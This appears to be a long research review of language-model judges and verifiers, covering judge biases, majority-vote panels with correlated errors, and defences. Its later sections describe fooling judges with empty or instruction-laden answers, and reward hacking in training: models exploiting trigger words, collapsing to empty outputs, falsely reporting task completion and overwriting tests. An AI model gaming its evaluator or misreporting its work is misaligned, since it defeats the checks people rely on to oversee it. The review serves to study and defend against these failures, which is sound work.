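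Preferring longer answers is reasonable if they contain more information. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Formatting might make an answer easier to read, but two people who looked at 30 of the formatted pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time.

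Zarei and colleagues found that the longer of two ordinary summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure dropped to 57%. A preference for longer summaries is weaker evidence of bias than a preference for padded text, because a longer summary may also report more of the article.

A developer can test whether length biases the judge in an equivalence check by adding harmless sentences to both correct and wrong candidates. If the judge then accepts more of the wrong ones, length is raising its false acceptance rate.

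### Model family and familiar wording

A judge that favours answers from its own model family may do so because those answers are better. To separate family bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Ties and verdicts that reversed with the order counted as half a win. Answers from Yi models won 49.7% of their comparisons when a Yi model judged them and an average of 42.1% when the other judges did. The advantage from a same-family judge was 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 each for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama.

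Comparing how each judge treats its own family and other families is a misleading way to measure bias, because the result mostly reflects the quality of the answers. By this measure, Qwen appears to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, but every judge rated Qwen's answers highly and few rated Yi's highly.

Other studies have found self-preference in some judges but not others. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to outputs from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Zarei and colleagues found no sign that GPT-OSS-120b favoured its own summaries more than the other judges did.

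Familiar wording may explain part of the preference. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in answers from their own family about twice the probability, on average, of tokens in other answers. When they adjusted for this statistically, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since a good answer might also be predictable. A direct test would reword an answer to make it more predictable to the judge without changing its meaning or quality. Awuni and colleagues recommend this experiment but haven't run it.

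### What a reference answer changes

Judges seem to favour answers from their own model family less when they have a reference answer. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, gave judges the correct answers to reading-comprehension questions and found no preference for answers from the same model or family. But they didn't run the same judges without the reference, and short answers such as names and dates leave little room for a recognisable style, so the type of question may partly explain the result.

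There is no comparable evidence for order or length. A judge that compares each candidate with the reference separately never sees two candidates together, so their order can't matter. The order of the candidate and the reference still could, and so could padding, since adding a reference doesn't change the candidate's length.

Providing a reference can introduce another bias, because a judge may reject a matching candidate when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, replacing the reference answers to science questions with random ones cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may not solve the problem, but the GPT-5 result is encouraging. Where the problem persists, several judges can make the same mistake, because models learn many of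 the same facts and misconceptions.

### Why more judges should help

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. It has three premises.

1. Each judge is right more than half of the time.
2. The judges' errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong doesn't make it more likely that another is.
3. Every judge reports its own verdict, and the majority decides.

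If all three are true, a majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Suppose five validators are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are.

| Validators who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8⁵ | 0.328 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 0.205 |
| At least 3 | sum | 0.942 |

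The majority is right 94.2% of the time. With 11 validators, the size of a GenLayer group after a first appeal, it would be right 98.8% of the time.

If each judge is right less than half the time, majority voting lowers accuracy. Five independent judges that are each right 40% of the time reach the right verdict only 32% of the time. Judges also have to be right more than half the time on correct answers and on wrong answers separately. If each judge accepts 87% of wrong answers, which was the best result for the model that checked olympiad solutions, a panel of five independent judges would accept 98% of them.

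### When some validators are dishonest

The third premise fails if some validators lie. Suppose a share α of them always votes for the wrong verdict, while the honest ones are right with probability p. In a large group, the right verdict gets a share (1 − α) × p of the votes, and it wins when

(1 − α) × p > 1/2, that is, when p > 1 / (2(1 − α))

With 10% dishonest validators, the honest ones have to be right more than 55.6% of the time, and with 30%, more than 71.4%. At 50%, no accuracy is high enough. *The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* gives the same formula for GenLayer, but it measures accuracy by agreement with the eventual majority, so its version doesn't guarantee a true result.

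The formula also describes large groups, but a small group can have a dishonest majority by chance. If 30% of the validators in a network are dishonest and the network picks groups at random, dishonest validators will hold a majority in about 16% of groups of five and 8% of groups of 11. If only 10% are dishonest, they will hold a majority in 0.9% of groups of five.

### Checking the same output many times

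Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a way to make bad outputs arbitrarily rare. A model generates an output, and n checkers vote on it independently. The checkers can all be the same model, as long as its answers have some randomness. If fewer than k of them approve, the model generates a new output and the vote starts again. The share of bad outputs among those that pass is

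b × P(bad passes) / (b × P(bad passes) + (1 − b) × P(good passes))

A bad output may have a fair chance of passing one checker but a much smaller chance of passing most checkers on a panel. Watts and Sokol prove that, under one condition, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checking rises.

Watts and Sokol tested the method on an algebra problem in which a user insists on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini gave in or otherwise got it wrong 62 times out of 100. Single checks by the same model approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. Watts and Sokol state that four approvals were required, but their formula gives the 15.5% they predicted only if three were enough. With a threshold of four, it gives about 3.7%. In a second test, the method reduced the rate at which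 a chatbot revealed a password from 22% to 3.2%.

Their more cautious estimate for the algebra problem is that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked answer. That extrapolates a very long way from at most 100 sampled answers to one problem, and it depends on the proof's condition that the output with the highest approval rate is a good one. Suppose the checkers approve a certain wrong answer 90% of the time and the best correct answer 80% of the time. A single check favours the wrong answer by 1.1 to 1, and ten unanimous checks favour it by 3.2 to 1. In Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made this kind of error about the distance correction, and asking it more often would only have made the wrong verdict more certain.

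*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* argues that validators running the same model cast independent votes if each uses its own random seed. This is true for any one question, just as repeated tosses of a biased coin are independent. But Condorcet's argument also requires the model to be right more than half of the time on that question, and an average of 80% across many questions doesn't ensure this. If a model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, five copies of it are right 80% of the time, not 94.2%. The post acknowledges that validators can share a bias and suggests giving them different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor.

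### Nine judges with about two votes

Using different models might make errors more independent than using different seeds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer to an equivalence check than choosing the better of two answers, because one way to define equivalence is that each sentence entails the other. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct.

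Kohli first measured how strongly the errors of every two judges were correlated. The correlation φ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

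If the average correlation φ stays the same, adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes.

Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, although nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong label.

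The sentence pairs were unusually hard to label because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But this can't explain all of the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs for which at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed correct answers.

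Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli didn't test prompts that assign different roles, so it remains unclear whether asking judges to act as lawyers and auditors would help.

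### What panels are still good for

Supporters of panels can object that comparing a panel with the best single judge is unfair, because a developer needs labelled answers to find out which judge is best. Kohli reports that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that a panel of varied small models beat single large judges across six datasets, but that the study compared the panel with the average judge. The error rates Kohli lists for nine judges imply an average accuracy of 67.5%, which Kohli's panel also beat, by 4.5 points. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which judges are good. With enough labelled answers, picking the best judge may cost less and be more accurate. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

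Another approach is to replace the simple majority with a different way of combining votes. Kohli tried one method that estimates each judge's typical errors from the pattern of agreement, and another that gives more weight to accurate judges. On the main test, they scored 70.7% and 72.2%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges err independently. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

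Kohli also describes CARE, a method that models the errors judges share and reportedly reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Kohli didn't test it but argues that it has the same limit. If it removed a quarter of the panel's errors on the main test, accuracy would rise from 72% to 79%, which would be useful but still far below 94%. No method can recover the right answer from the votes alone when all the judges agree on the wrong one.

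Panels can still cancel biases that point in different directions. An evaluator can show half the judges the answers in one order and half in the other, and can use one judge from each model family so that no family gets an extra vote. In Awuni and colleagues' data, panels with a judge from the same family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked the work of a Qwen model that was given misleading cues, such as a false appeal to authority. A checker from another family did better than one from the same family on three of the four kinds of cue. Variety can therefore help against a particular known bias, though it did little against the errors in Kohli's test.

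A panel's verdict is also less reliable when its judges disagree. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of items when all nine judges agreed but on only 63.1% when at least one dissented. A developer could send the disputed cases to a person, along with a sample of the unanimous ones, since the panel was wrong on about one in eleven of those.

Protection against one dishonest or broken validator doesn't require independent errors. Suppose four honest validators run the same model, so they are always right or wrong together, and they are right 80% of the time. A fifth validator that always lies can't outvote them, so the group is still right 80% of the time, whereas every result would be wrong if the liar decided alone. If the honest validators' errors were independent, at least three of the four would have to be right, which happens 81.9% of the time. The liar removes most of the gain from independence,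 but the group still does slightly better than one honest validator.

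## Outputs shaped to win the judge's approval

The error rates so far describe ordinary mistakes. But the judge accepts some outputs because of their form, whether or not they are right. Either someone wrote them that way or training selected for that form. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on these.

| Route to a false acceptance | Who shapes the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
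| A candidate written to sway the judge | whoever submits it | a leader surrounds a wrong result with text that makes it look finished and checked |
| Instructions in material the judge reads | whoever wrote the material | a web page contains a sentence addressed to any language model that checks it |
| Training on the judge's verdicts | nobody on purpose | a model tries many kinds of answer, and training reinforces those the judge accepts |

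*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) treats a verdict as a function of the samples being evaluated and the context, which includes the developer's instructions. The judge model receives both as one stream of text, so words in a sample can affect the verdict in ways that have nothing to do with the answer.

### Answers that contain no answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they came across the problem when a training run collapsed. Their model had stopped solving the questions and wrote only short, generic opening phrases. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting these even though it had the reference answer.

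They then tested ten responses of this kind on a range of judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were generic openings in several languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. The questions came from five datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
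|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe older models. No known study has repeated the test on judges released in 2026. Accuracy on ordinary answers is probably still a poor guide to this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B gave the right verdict on 94.3% of the answers in VerifyBench, and Llama 3 70B on 92.5%.

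The rates also varied between datasets, in different directions for different judges. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of the empty responses to questions from many subjects and 28.2% of those to competition problems, while GPT-4o accepted 10.4% on the many-subject questions and 3.6% on the competition problems. A developer therefore has to run the test on their own questions, which takes little effort because it needs no labelled answers.

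### What makes a judge accept them

The judge's prompt can greatly affect how often it accepts a response. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the MATH benchmark. Perhaps a judge that sees the question sometimes assesses whether the reference answers it and ignores the response.

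This may also explain why two studies conflict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tried similar empty responses on Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted only 0.4% of them. The paper describes adding the question to the prompt as an improvement for its trained verifiers, which suggests that its general models judged without the question.

Removing the question is not always possible. For example, whether "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" depends on what the question asks. Removing the question also helped much less on the general reasoning dataset, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

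Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was an unreliable defense. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate of accepting empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models weren't consistently safer either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined a low acceptance rate with good ordinary judgment, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

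*From Accuracy to Robustness* found that verifiers that give a verdict directly resisted manipulation better than those that write out their reasoning. It suggests two explanations, that a misleading candidate can steer the reasoning and that training only on verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features. The second fits the evidence better, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts in its standard test but accepted two thirds of the empty responses. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labelled verdicts, which produced Multi-sub RM, lowered its rate of accepting them from 12.6% to 1.1%.

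Judges can also mistake signs of effort for success when nobody is trying to fool them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on records of AI agents that had either completed a task or wrongly reported completing it. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and always scoring true successes above false ones gets 1, even with a full description of what the task required. The judges took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of completion, whether or not those actions had changed anything.

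They also rated agents that admitted failure below agents that falsely reported success. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, training would probably encourage false reports.

### Instructions in the material being judged

A judge may follow an instruction contained in the output it is judging. *From Accuracy to Robustness* measured this on 471 mathematics problems by giving judges wrong answers that contained such instructions.

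| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.3% |
| The same model after training as a verifier | 16.1% |
| xVerify, two sizes | 0.0% and 0.4% |

The models specialised in mathematics were much easier to mislead than general models of the same size. Training as a verifier made one model more vulnerable, while the xVerify models resisted almost completely, so the training method evidently matters. A success rate of 0.0% in 471 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%. The misleading texts were also fixed in advance, and someone who words an instruction for a particular judge may succeed more often.

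In this test, the instruction was part of the candidate. If it is instead in a source that all of a network's validators load, they may all follow it. Appealing to more validators then won't help much, but using a second source from a different publisher would.

The usual precaution is to keep data apart from instructions. The developer puts the rules in the part of the prompt reserved for instructions, puts the candidate and any source in a marked field, and tells the judge to treat everything in that field as text to assess. The program must also remove any copies of the field's markers from the text, since they could make the field appear to end early. This lowers the risk but can't eliminate it, because the model still reads the field and has learned only imperfectly to treat it differently. Gupta and Joshi don't list this precaution among the ten families of mitigation in their survey,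 so its effect on judges that supply rewards is largely unknown.

A stronger precaution is to keep the text away from the judge. If a program extracts the height of Everest as a number and a unit, those two values can't contain an instruction. A sports result can come from a site's structured data, without the surrounding article. This doesn't work for summaries and explanations, because the judge has to read the full text to assess them.

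### Rejecting empty responses and training on them

The simplest defence against empty responses is to reject, before the judge runs, any response from which a program can't extract an answer of the right type, such as a number, an option letter or a date. This check takes almost no compute, and a response can't pass it through persuasive wording alone.

Rejecting empty outputs could prevent many of the failures that occur in training. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which models learned from a judge that returned only yes or no. In five of ten runs on MATH, the model collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and 88% of the judge's false acceptances were of empty outputs.

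The rule rejects a correct answer if the extraction program misreads its format, so a developer should log and inspect what it rejects. It also accepts any value of the right type, so a model can get a failing response past the rule by adding an arbitrary number. The judge must still detect that the number is wrong. For open-ended answers, the rule can require little more than a minimum length.

Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on such responses as a defence. They had GPT-4o-mini write worked solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. A typical fragment restates the task without starting to solve it. They added the fragments to the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model again.

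| Training of the 7-billion-parameter judge | Empty responses accepted, all datasets | General reasoning dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The same plus 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, but the fragments removed most of what was left. Adding the fragments barely changed the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without). None of the tested responses appeared in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

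Still, both the fragments and the tested responses lack an answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge would reject a complete but false solution, or a wrong answer followed by a claim to have checked it. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has used this defence while a model was learning from the judge's verdicts.

### Random errors in training

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's errors, even if nobody was looking for them. Whether this happens depends mainly on whether the judge errs at random or in response to patterns that the model can produce.

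In the training method that Rad and colleagues analyse, an answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same problem, divided by σ, the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If errors are random, a correct answer earns J more than a wrong one on average, so

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ

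Suppose half of the answers are correct and the checker flips 40% of its verdicts at random. Correct answers then earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, so J is 0.2. Since half of all rewards are 1, σ is 0.5 and the difference is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A perfect checker would give a difference of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The errors reduce the learning signal to a fifth of its strength, but it still points towards correct answers.

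Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested an error rate this high. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward for every answer to 40% of the questions, so training favoured wrong answers on those questions. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, where J is 0.

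This result probably overstates how much noise models can tolerate in general. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the same model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers, and it reached 70.2% before declining. Much of the improvement therefore came from bringing out abilities the model already had. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. They also cite evidence that related Qwen models had seen MATH-500 problems before, since one could complete more than half of them from partial text.

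### Errors the model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* avoids familiar questions by generating new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the correct answers are known, the researchers could add one error at a time to a perfect checker and measure the effect. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table gives their accuracy after training.

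| The checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
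| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly accepting half of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 points. The error involving "python" affected few responses at first because the model seldom used the word, but accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Ranking the two checkers by J measured before training would have put them in the wrong order.

The two trigger words had different effects because they changed the models' working in different ways. After writing "Certainly", the models mostly worked through the sum as before. To use "python", they began writing code and, because they couldn't run it, invented the output. Training rewarded this habit until it replaced the arithmetic. Once the checker accepted every response in a group, all the rewards were equal, so training could no longer correct the mistake.

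The researchers measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if these responses tend to be better than the rest. The outcome also depends on how often the trigger appears before training. Two three-word phrases had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but one appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and the other in 5.9%. Rewarding the more common phrase reduced accuracy to 2%, whereas the model rewarded for the rarer one stopped using it and reached 89%.

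A model can't exploit a checker's error if it never produces the text that triggers it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker were perfect. The models also didn't exploit the error when the checker accepted responses containing "python" only half of the time.

Systematic false rejections did far less harm because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. But if the checker rejects every answer on a subject, the model gets no reward there and learns nothing.

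### A tolerance becomes the target

These experiments show a risk of reusing an evaluation tolerance as a reward. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell within the 10% margin, so greater precision earned no more reward, and training stalled at 69.2% for Qwen3-1.7B.

Accepting only numbers on one side of the right answer made things worse, even though it halved the margin and lowered the initial false acceptance rate. The one-sided reward apparently taught the models to overestimate or underestimate. With an instruction-tuned model that could already get close to the right answer, training collapsed at every margin tested except the narrowest, 0.01%, where it made no progress.

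If the task really allows an error of 10%, the model has learned what the developer asked for. But developers often choose a margin to forgive rounding while still wanting the exact result. That is reasonable when scoring a finished model, because the margin doesn't affect how the model answers, but a margin used in training does. A developer can avoid the problem by rewarding only exact answers where they exist, or by using the narrowest margin that covers legitimate rounding.

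### Errors in real checkers

Models don't exploit every systematic error in a real checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept some faulty programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but training didn't make such programs more common in any of the three model families tested. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20. The errors were concentrated in particular tasks, and the models apparently found no general way to trigger them.

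A judge is riskier than a rule-based checker because a single phrase may fool it on every question. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a small verifier rechecked answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training the verifier for this task had made it better at classifying ordinary answers. But after about 450 steps of training the model it graded, the reward rose sharply while the model's true performance fell. The model had learned to answer with a single character or long stretches of meaningless text.

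The untrained version of the same verifier accepted nearly a quarter of empty symbols in a separate test, but the model never exploited this during training. The researchers suspect the model was too weak to find the error. A stronger model might have found it, so one successful training run doesn't show that a verifier is safe to use in the next one.

### What a better verifier adds as a reward

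*xVerify* (2025) reports that even its smallest verifier classified answers more accurately than every other method tested except GPT-4o. However, Gupta and Joshi report that training a model with rewards from xVerify improved it by only 0.8 points over training with rewards from the rule-based Math-Verify library.

Part of the reason may be that the model adapts. Xin found that Math-Verify often rejects correct answers because of formatting details, but a model in training can learn the format Math-Verify accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their answers in a box to match the accepted format. Many of the false rejections that a better verifier could correct then disappear without one.

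*TinyV* examines correct answers that rule-based checkers reject. Two language models both judged 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers to be correct. These errors do the most harm when the model being trained seldom succeeds. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for about 50% of the problems, while language models found none for only 35%. A problem with no rewarded answer gives the model nothing to learn from, so the checker's errors wasted about 15% of the problems.

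The remedy was a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that rechecked only rejected answers and made each training step about 6% longer.

| Model trained | Average with rules alone | With the second look | Gain | Gain without the hard-to-verify benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Most of the gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, which the TinyV team built from questions whose answers are hard for rules to verify. A second check should help with such questions, but a developer whose answers are mostly plain numbers should expect a smaller gain. Gupta and Joshi also point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported. This matters because a model could learn to trigger wrong acceptances.

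### Defences tested during training

The most direct defence is to find inputs that fool the judge and train it to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu did this and then used the hardened judge to train models. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false acceptances per training run fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the improvement in the average. Hardening prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had allowed across two datasets.

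The researchers still found new inputs that the hardened judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Repeating the process would presumably fix those weaknesses too, but there is no evidence that it would ever produce a judge that accepts no such inputs.

Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances while a model was training. Each covered one task or a few models.

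| Defence | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the judge on inputs that fooled it | one pairing of model and judge | no collapses, but new inputs still work |
| Use a trained verifier that gives direct verdicts | mathematics | reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts |
| Alternate with a perfect checker | decimal sums | every tenth step mostly prevented stalling, but preventing collapse took every second step |
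| Check the rule a model infers, as well as its predictions | logic puzzles | almost no gap between reward and true performance |
| Use a model that scores reasoning steps only when every answer in a group fails | mathematics | avoided the exploitation seen when that model supplied the whole reward |
| Remove examples of cheating from earlier training data | tasks where the model could overwrite the tests | models no longer inherited the habit |
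| Reduce the reward when internal activity resembles a known shortcut | tasks where the model could overwrite the evaluator | cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts |

In the last result, the model still cheats a quarter of the time, and its share of correct programs rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%. Alternating with a perfect checker didn't remove the trigger either, because the models learned to include the trigger and also solve the problem, which passed both checkers. This is acceptable if the trigger is a harmless word, but the model will probably return to exploiting it if the perfect checker is removed.

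The evidence also comes mostly from one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo3-7B responded differently from Qwen models to some errors, so the results may not carry over to other families.

### Measuring errors on the trained model's own outputs

Error rates measured on a fixed set of labelled answers apply to the kinds of answer in that set, but training changes what the model writes. In the decimal sums, the false acceptance rate of the checker with the 10% margin rose to nearly 100%, although the checker never changed. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result with a weak judge of medical answers. Among the criteria the judge newly credited as training went on, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%.

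Correcting the reward with old error rates can hide the problem. Suppose a judge had a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5% before training, and the model now earns an average reward of 0.90. Correcting for those rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 94%. But if the model has learned to write only empty responses, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, its true accuracy is 0%.

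*From Accuracy to Robustness* found the failure at step 450 by having GPT-4o check the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. A developer can do the same and compare the second checker's acceptance rate with the training reward. If the reward rises while the acceptance rate stays flat or falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge. A sudden drop in response length is another warning sign, and it appeared in the run that led Zhao and colleagues to the problem.

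These checks have to continue throughout training. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Models never exploited two of them and took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit the others, so a 50-step trial would have revealed no exploitation.

The second checker can also be fooled. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of the empty responses in the 2025 test, and Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to pass both the judge used in training and the stronger judge meant to catch them. If exact rules can check the answers, the second checker should be a program that applies those rules. Otherwise, people need to read a random sample of outputs at each stage, including some that both judges accepted.
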